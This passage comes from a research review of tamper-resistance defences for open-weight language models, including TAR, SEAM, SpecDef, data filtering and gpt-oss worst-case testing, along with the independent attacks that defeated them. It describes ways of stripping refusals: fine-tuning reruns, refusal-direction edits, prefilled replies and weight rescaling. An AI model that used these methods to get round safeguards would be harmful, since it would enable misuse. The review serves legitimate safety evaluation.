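λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that an attacker ends up with after starting from θ.
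- E is the average over the simulated attacks.
- D_TR is a collection of dangerous text. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked copy still handles that text badly.
- D_retain is a collection of ordinary text, and L_retain measures the damage to ordinary ability. It adds the model's usual prediction loss on this text to the squared distance between its activations and those it had before the loop began.
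- λ_TR and λ_retain are fixed numbers that set how much each goal counts.

The third step of the loop is the difficult one, because an exact calculation would have to trace how all 64 of the attacker's updates depended on the starting weights, which takes a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as shifting the weights by a fixed amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a single weight of 2.0 and the simulated attack moves it to −1.0. The tamper-resistance loss has a slope of −4 there, so a larger weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, TAR raises the original weight from 2.0 to 2.4, applying the change that would have lowered the loss at −1.0.

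The choice of L_TR also mattered. In a 2023 paper on "self-destructing models", Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues had tried a similar method on an older kind of language model, making the attacker's loss as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell back to a low level. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over the possible next words. By the end of training, the copy's predictions stayed uncertain throughout the simulated attack.

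### The original claims

The researchers attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, many of which were not used in the training. The table gives average WMDP scores. RMU is an earlier method for suppressing knowledge.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | RMU, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
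| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps by 28 simulated adversaries. The revised version claims "hundreds of steps" and 26 adversaries.

TAR lowered scores on general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average, and TamperBench also found that it cut general ability.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge suppressed, so the case for it depends mostly on that second use. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

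### SEAM: making the attack ruin the model

The main alternative lets the attacker's training go ahead but makes it damage the model. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes one such method, SEAM, which makes the model lose ordinary abilities as it is trained for harmful ones.

Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker's step changes the weights by −η g_h, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, this changes the ordinary loss by

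−η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. SEAM trains the model to push cos φ towards −1, so that the gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and η is 0.01. If cos φ is 0.2, the attacker's step lowers the ordinary loss by 0.012, so the model improves slightly at everything else. If cos φ is −0.9, the same step raises the ordinary loss by 0.054.

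A short attack might end before the damage adds up. SEAM therefore also raises the model's starting loss on harmful answers, which forces the attacker to take more steps.

The term "self-destructive" somewhat overstates SEAM's protection. A smart card that erases its key when opened gives a thief one try, but an attacker whose model collapses can start again from another copy with different settings. SEAM therefore succeeds only if every attack within the attacker's budget ends in collapse.

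### The same attacks, run five times

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google re-tested TAR and an older defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise tries to turn a model's activations on harmful text into noise. The team tested the published models, mostly with attacks that the original papers claimed the defences could withstand.

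They first reran three of TAR's own attacks with the original code, five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the reruns, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original figures were accurate but came from unlucky runs, and a real attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result.

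Small changes made the attacks more reliable. Standard public training software worked better than the original paper's own code, and a slightly different training schedule recovered most of the knowledge every time. Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason some of the original attacks had failed. The first few updates to a TAR model were very large, the loss jumped, and the model broke. Once an attacker avoids that early instability, little resistance remains. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in the earlier objective and had chosen their own objective to avoid it.

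The way the original paper averaged its results hid another weakness. Of the 28 adversaries, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used the cheaper method LoRA, which largely broke TAR. The original paper reported this, but two results out of 28 barely move an average. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) separates a guarantee against one attack from a robust guarantee, which must hold for every attack in a stated family. An attacker is free to choose, so the relevant cost is

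min over A in F of cost(A),

where F is the family of attacks. The average over F can be high while this minimum is close to zero.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether TAR had removed the knowledge. They fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless text that could not have taught it the suppressed material, and its biology score largely recovered, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. An early TAR model scored above 45% with no tampering when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology.

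RepNoise did no better. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues largely restored its compliance with harmful questions by training it on 100 harmless examples.

### Training for longer

An attacker can also keep the same settings and train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six other defences to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each on harmful examples. They measured harmfulness with the StrongREJECT score, and general ability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

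In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

Other results were more mixed:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness, release → end | General ability, release → end |
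|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

These figures are for the highest learning rate, although VAA kept Zephyr below 0.069 at all three rates. CTRAP, a self-destruction method, removed some of the attacked model's ability but left it usable. VAA, which trains refusals to survive small changes to the weights, is the one clear success, but it reduced Zephyr's ability from the undefended model's score of 0.664 at release.

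Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one dataset, and did not test TAR or SEAM. They also say they cannot tell whether VAA would hold on Zephyr under an attack longer than their longest one.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM assume that an attacker will fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked what happens if the attacker doesn't bother. They tried two methods from earlier cases: editing the refusal direction out of the weights, and supplying the opening words of a compliant reply. They applied SEAM and a refusal version of TAR to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct themselves. For SEAM, the edit had these effects on the share of harmful requests that succeeded:

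| Test | Ordinary model, before → after edit | SEAM model, before → after edit |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% |

These figures are generous to the attacker, because a request counted as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. But just ten versions, chosen in advance on separate prompts, achieved 85% of the full result on average.

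The results for TAR are less clear. In the main comparison, the edit raised its rate on BeaverTails only from 5% to 26%, but another experiment in the same paper gives 83% for an edited TAR model on that test. TAR also damaged general knowledge the most, scoring 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the ordinary model. Supplying the opening words raised most rates for these models by less than ten points.

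Kuo and colleagues point out that a defence against fine-tuning leaves harmful knowledge from pretraining in the model, where other methods can reach it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, found the same weakness in a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The model gave harmful answers substantially more often when it received hostile instructions with the start of the answer supplied, or when refusal was removed from its activations.

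### Claimed and measured budgets

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made the best independent measurement of TAR's attack budget in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They counted the fine-tuning steps a model needed to score above 60% on the WMDP biology questions, at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, the TAR model still scored 31% when they stopped after 510 steps. At the other four, it needed between 66 and 126 steps on average. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B, which started from a higher score, needed 10 to 30 steps at those four rates, so TAR made the attack roughly three to seven times as long.

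| Defence | Developers' claim | Independent result |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, first version | withstands up to 5,000 steps | best of five runs above 60% within 1,000 steps (Qi and colleagues); 66–126 steps at four of five learning rates (Rosati and colleagues) |
| TAR, revised version | withstands hundreds of steps | the same |
| RepNoise | over 90% refusals after 10,000 harmful examples | 100 harmless examples largely restore compliance (Qi and colleagues) |
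| SEAM | harmful fine-tuning ruins the model | 73–96% of harmful requests succeed with no fine-tuning (Kuo and colleagues) |

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fairly small model cost about $200. At that rate, 5,000 steps would cost about $100 and 126 steps about $2.50, though these figures are rough because steps vary in size. The post adds that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps grows with model size. The cost of defeating a defence like TAR on the largest open-weight models is therefore unknown.

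### The defender moves first

Zloczower and colleagues attribute these failures to the order of events. The defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then studies the finished weights and chooses the data, settings and length of training. Each of the fifteen defences they surveyed anticipates only a limited range of attacks, represented for example by a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. More training can move the model outside that range, and nothing enforces the protection after release because the attacker updates the weights on their own machine.

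In TAR, lengthening an attack adds far more computation for the defender than for the attacker, because the defender has to simulate in every training round each extra step that the attacker runs only once. With one simulated attack per round and no shortcuts, 750 rounds of 64 steps come to 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. Simulating 5,000-step attacks in the same way would take 3.75 million steps.

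Qi and colleagues compare durable safeguards to burglary ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They recommend that claims about AI safeguards also be limited to specific tools and a specific amount of time. Fifteen minutes is useful in a bank because an alarm brings a guard, but nobody will interrupt a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model at home.

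### Protecting software on the attacker's machine

Cryptographers had already studied a related problem. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked whether a general method could scramble any program so that it still worked but its code revealed nothing beyond what a user could learn by running it. Such a method would let a company distribute software with a secret hidden inside.

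They proved that no method can do this for every program. Their proof constructs a program that outputs a secret only when its input is another program that behaves the same way. A user who can only send inputs to a remote copy has almost no chance of guessing such a program. But anyone who has the code, however thoroughly scrambled, can run the program on its own code to get the secret.

The theorem does not settle the question for AI models, because it concerns specially built programs and leaves open that secrets can be hidden in many ordinary ones. Cryptographers have since constructed weaker kinds of scrambling. The theorem is also about hiding information, whereas TAR is meant to stop people from altering a model in useful ways. Still, the theorem shows that an attacker who has the code can gain something that no amount of remote use would provide, which is also the practical difference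 between an open-weight model and a hosted one.

### The limits of slowing an attacker down

Rosati and colleagues prove a result about weights directly. They treat resistance to fine-tuning as a matter of speed: how many steps does the attacker's training need? Under the best standard method, and with simplifying assumptions about the shape of the loss, the guaranteed number of steps is about

√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε),

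where θ₀ is the released weights, θ* the weights the attacker wants, ε the error the attacker will accept, and L a measure of how sharply the loss curves. The defender cannot do much about the distance between θ₀ and θ*, because a pretrained model already starts close to most things that anyone would train it to do. That leaves L. If the defender makes L 10,000 times as large, the number of steps grows 100-fold.

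SpecDef raises L without changing the model's answers. In a toy model with a single weight of 2, it would replace that weight with two weights in a row, 20,000 and 0.0001. Their product is still 2, so the output is the same. But if training then raises the second weight by only 0.001, the product jumps from 2 to 22, so training must take tiny steps or the model stops working. With a strong enough setting, SpecDef made fine-tuning collapse at every learning rate tried on Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on ordinary tests hardly changed.

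The same paper proves that this protection cannot stop a knowledgeable attacker. If M is the largest scaling in the defended weights, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times as large. When M is one million, a model three times as large reduces the scaling to 100. If the defender raises M to 100 million, the attacker can still reduce it to 100 with a model four times as large. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions, scaling up weight matrices is the only way to raise L without limit, so the result covers a broad class of defences.

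In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing the strongest version of SpecDef required about ten times as many weights. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That is manageable for a model this small. For one with hundreds of billions of weights, a tenfold increase would stop most individuals but not a government.

The theorem does not apply to defences that work in other ways. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at special hardware and encryption. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), aims to limit what the model knows rather than slow fine-tuning.

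### What a delay is worth

People share stripped models, so a defence that can be removed delays attackers only until the first capable person publishes a copy, which everyone else can then download. Defenders of this research can reply that even temporary protection has value. Qi and colleagues grant that such defences may make attacks more expensive in some cases, and Rosati and colleagues expect them to deter people with little skill or money. This would be a strong argument if every attacker had to strip the model separately.

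Delaying the removal of safeguards is more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A company that customises a model with harmless data doesn't want to remove the model's refusals and won't search for settings that defeat a safeguard. Qi and colleagues consider protection against accidents real progress, provided that developers say plainly that they offer nothing more. This protection needs its own tests, since harmless examples were enough to undo RepNoise.

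VAA's result on Zephyr is a fair reason to continue the research. On Qwen3-8B, however, harmfulness under the same defence rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. A developer would have had to run the attacks to know which of the two results to expect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods for suppressing knowledge.

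### Weights that nobody can correct

A defence that prevented every change to a model would also prevent repairs. SpecDef blocks training on all data, harmful or not. A hospital could not adapt such a model to its own records, and a researcher who found that it gave dangerous medical advice could not train the fault away. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope that later versions will block only particular kinds of training.

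TAR and SEAM are meant to be selective, since each targets a collection of harmful text. But the developer chooses that collection before release and may choose badly. If safety training has taught a model to refuse legitimate questions about contraception, for example, a method that makes refusals hard to remove will also protect that mistake. The developer can keep an unprotected copy and publish a corrected version, but everyone else will find the mistake hard to fix, even after the developer has lost interest or gone out of business.

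The rings in Multics stopped O'Hara from changing the access list but let an authorised administrator change it, because the system could check who was making the request. Model weights contain no such check. An update has the same effect whoever makes it, so a defence can discriminate only by the content of the training data or the cost of the training. A defence based on cost will stop a small laboratory trying to correct a model more reliably than it stops a well-funded attacker trying to misuse one.

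## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance: open models that do not rely on refusal

Defences such as TAR are meant to keep refusals or suppressed knowledge in place while an attacker changes the weights. In August 2025 two groups published work that assumed the attacker would succeed. OpenAI measured how dangerous its new open-weight model, gpt-oss, would be once somebody removed its safeguards. Researchers at AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training text, so that removing its safeguards would expose less.

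### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker will not use the model as released. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, they fine-tuned the larger of its two versions, which has about 120 billion weights, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. They kept the altered models private.

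OpenAI assumed the attacker was a skilled, well-funded team that could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is far larger than the 20 cents Qi and colleagues spent on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI wanted to know the most harm anyone could do with the weights, not how cheaply someone could remove the refusals.

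Removing the refusals was again easy. Another round of training that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0%, and the model kept its score on a hard science exam. The team then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

Fine-tuning greatly raised gpt-oss's scores on some biology tests. On one that asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the approximate expert level of 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from access to the browser. The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made extra training material for that weakness. Asking it the same question many times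 and taking the most common answer did not help either.

The attack did little to improve the model's performance in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no other method the team tried added more than four percentage points. In five simulated computer networks, no version completed an attack without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up too early on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

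### Why OpenAI released it

Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune it to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

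On the first question, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of the four in-house biology tests and below it on the other three. It did no better than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was too. On four further biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3.

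On the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest, by a small margin. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. That bias works against OpenAI's conclusion, which makes it more believable.

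The comparison with o3 is weaker support than it looks because OpenAI can monitor and withdraw o3 but not gpt-oss, so the two can carry different risks even with the same test score. Outsiders also cannot easily check where High begins. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology but did not disclose them.

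METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The threat model also did not cover cases such as a biology company that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the argument from existing models. If each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the best one available, a long series of acceptable releases can lead to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in a single release. They therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well as added risk. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

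### How developers judged later open models

Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company aimed for customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. Two weeks later, the company wrote in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" when anyone can retrain the model.

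Thinking Machines ran its own tests, hired four outside organisations, and fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. These versions did no better than existing open models on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber tasks. This is the same argument as OpenAI's second one, but the fine-tuning test was apparently narrower, since Thinking Machines describes training Inkling to comply, whereas OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at the dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines grants that matching existing models is not enough, and says it also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use.

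GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), was a harder case because it did advance what open models could do. The company had trained it to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners earlier access. Z.ai also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A researcher quoted there believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

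Early access gives defenders a chance to repair software before attackers have the same tool, and this benefit lasts after the release. But by November, people were sharing copies of the model without the safeguards added during the delay. Two weeks is also a short time to repair thousands of flaws, because every user of the affected software has to install the repairs.

### Filtering the training text

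If an attacker can always reach what a model knows, a developer can try to limit what it learns. OpenAI made a modest attempt at this with gpt-oss by filtering out harmful text and roughly halving several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability that was trained without this reduction. Halving the datasets may have had little effect because the remaining data still left a lot to learn.

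Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. Their target was biology that serves as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, as measured by the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which another AI model had drawn up from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two listed terms went straight into the training data. About 92% passed.
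2. A small trained classifier read the remaining documents and discarded those it judged to be about the target subject.

The strongest version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist caught, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of those for a final, more specialised phase. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training, because most documents needed only a word search.

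The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Apart from the filtering, the models had the same design and amount of training, so differences between them are probably due to the filter. An experiment that only altered a finished model could not have shown the filter's effect.

WMDP was an unreliable measure, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the choices together, and measured the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

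Deep Ignorance found that the filter did not noticeably harm other abilities, with no overall loss on a general knowledge exam with the biology topics left out, or on three tests of common sense and reading. However, the models were weak by 2025 standards. Training stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP, so the experiment does not show how much the same filter would harm a leading model's other abilities.

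### The attacks that filtering withstood

The main attack fine-tuned each model on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text close to the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that this was more than ten times better than earlier defences, since most of those had failed within a few hundred steps. They chose not to test TAR, which they considered compute-intensive and harmful to the model's other abilities.

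Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. This is the clearest advantage of filtering over the defences that Qi, Wei and colleagues broke with harmless examples. Filtering holds up because unrelated training can uncover knowledge that a model still has but cannot teach it facts it never saw.

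An attack that directly disturbed the model's activations did better than expected, raising its multiple-choice scores. The same attack failed on the version of the test without visible choices, so the model may have become better at taking tests without learning any biology. The researchers also tried to strengthen the defence by fine-tuning on documents with false biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores.

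The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, so somebody who can run 1,000 steps can usually run 10,000, as O'Brien and colleagues concede. They think the main obstacle may be getting good data, and note that WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Those are fairly harmless, and material that would teach a model to help with an actual weapon should be harder to obtain. But nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such data relates to what an attacker gains from it.

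Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Models trained on text without toxic content have not consistently resisted attacks better than other models, and some were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that insulting people or trying to comply with a request takes no precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory method depends on facts found in a small share of documents. Filtering would therefore do little to prevent fraud, harassment and propaganda.

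### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. An agent with a search tool could fetch such passages itself.

How much this matters depends on what the user lacked. The researchers point out that somebody who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. A capable model might still explain the passage, connect it with others and notice mistakes in the user's plan, none of which requires memorising the facts. The multiple-choice questions did not test this help.

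Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it fail the questions even when the prompt included the passage. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either method alone. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the passage.

Thinking Machines raises a related concern that larger models might work out some of the missing facts by general reasoning. The *Deep Ignorance* models were too small and weak to test this.

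### The same answers at a different learning speed

In October 2026, a team led by Domenic Rosati, who also led the SpecDef study, argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no trace of the harmful information may still relearn it quickly. How fast a model learns depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what it knows.

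Their simplest example is a model with a single weight, a. The question x is either +1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model answers a × x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it answers 0 to everything and nobody can learn the right answer from its output. The loss is

L = ½(a − 1)²,

which is 0.5 at release. Its slope there is a − 1 = −1. With a step size of 1, one fine-tuning update gives

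a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1,

and the loss is now 0. The model contained no information about the answer and still learned it perfectly in one step, because the question already held everything it needed.

Splitting the weight in two shows how the arrangement matters. Let the model answer a × b × x, so that only the product of the two weights affects the answer. All three of these models answer 0 at release:

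| Weights at release (a, b) | Weights after one update | Answer after one update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | x (correct) |
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01x |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0, however long the training |

Rosati's team gives the first and last cases, and the middle one follows from the same arithmetic. If p is the product ab and η the step size, a small update changes p by about

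η(a² + b²)(1 − p).

At release, a² + b² is 1 in the first model and 0.01 in the second, so the second learns about 100 times more slowly at first. Anyone with the second model's weights can multiply b by ten and divide a by ten, which leaves its answers the same but makes it learn as fast as the first.

Large language models also contain pairs of weight sets that affect the output only through their product. An attacker can scale one set up and the other down by the same factor without changing the output. This takes a single pass through the file and needs no data or training. SpecDef used a similar rescaling to make a model slow to train.

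Rosati's team tried this on two of the models O'Brien and colleagues published, one unfiltered and one with the strongest filter. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, held out another 100 questions, and ran each version three times.

| Model | Accuracy on practised questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on practised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
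| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling closed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the practised questions and cut it from 14.7 points to 6 on the new ones. The last row also shows a problem with measuring resistance in training steps. The unfiltered model had all its knowledge, and rescaling did not change its answers, but it made the model look harder to attack than the filtered one.

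### What the challenge leaves standing

Rosati's team concludes that the tamper resistance reported for the filtered models is just an artefact of how their weights are arranged. They are right that a guarantee based only on the absence of information cannot ensure resistance to more than one training step, because the single-weight model would satisfy it. They are also right that a fair test must let the attacker rescale the weights first. But their experiment supports a weaker conclusion about *Deep Ignorance* than the one they draw.

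Rosati's team trained on the test's own questions for 293 steps, whereas the original attack by O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text for up to 10,000. Training on questions also teaches test-taking. The filtered model scored 45.3% on new questions, almost exactly the score from always choosing the longest answer. Rescaling raised this to 54.0%, so test-taking of that sort cannot explain the whole result, but it could account for much of what the filtered model seemed to relearn.

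The comparison also gives the filtered model an advantage, because the experiment includes a faster version of that model only, while an attacker would pick the fastest version of either. A faster version of the unfiltered model might have reopened the gap. The differences are also fairly small for a test of 100 questions, where results for the rescaled filtered model varied by about five points between runs. The argument is exact only for the simplest training method, and Rosati's team says that others need their own analysis.

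The researchers write that filtering can still slow an attack, and that their result concerns guarantees. The result also does not contradict the finding that a filtered model knows less before anyone fine-tunes it. A rescaled model learns faster from the material it is given, but the attacker still has to find that material. Rosati's team already had over a thousand suitable questions.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers worked, became more cautious about pretraining data filtering in the same month. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes a study of protein models, which are smaller and learn mostly from biological data instead of ordinary text. Filtering removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but it was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The institute still considers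 filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open weights, since undoing it often takes much more computation than undoing changes made after training.

### Rules for safeguards that users can remove

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting them. Under the Code, providers of models with systemic risk should make their safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and take into account how they release the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that the Code accounts for the difficulty of monitoring an open-weight model after release, and therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on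 the model.

No refusal training for open weights has met the standard on fine-tuning, if the standard is read strictly. A provider could still comply by showing that the model is not dangerous without its refusals, as OpenAI tried to do. These duties probably don't apply to people who remove the refusals after release, as Gomes argued.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published in November 2026, is more explicit. Its developers recommend assessing an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and setting the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model with the same abilities. Before release, developers should attack their own model by fine-tuning, by editing its weights and by other means, and give auditors full access to the weights. The framework sorts models into three zones:

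| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, including for stripped or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with mitigations by the developer and by hosting sites | Staged or restricted release |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks | Suspend the release |

The condition for the green zone assumes that refusals offer no protection against an attacker, which fits the evidence. It also gives little weight to filters that run beside the model, though the framework recommends them against accidents and unskilled misuse. The framework rates filtering training data as one of the most durable defences available, but warns that users can supply the missing facts. That assessment cites *Deep Ignorance* but does not address the rescaling result from the month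 before.

Placing a model in a zone requires an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely users and how well society could cope with misuse. The framework gives no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish. Its main example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3, which ended with the full weights online. Z.ai has an interest in finding that release acceptable, and without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it has applied its own rule, a problem METR also found with OpenAI.

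## Constitutional Classifiers: a separate check run by the provider

Filters are more useful on hosted models than on open-weight ones, for which the Z.ai and Concordia framework discounts them. The provider of a hosted model can pass every message through a separate program that users cannot remove.

Anthropic has published a detailed account of such a check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless, instead of answering it.

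### From written rules to a trained filter

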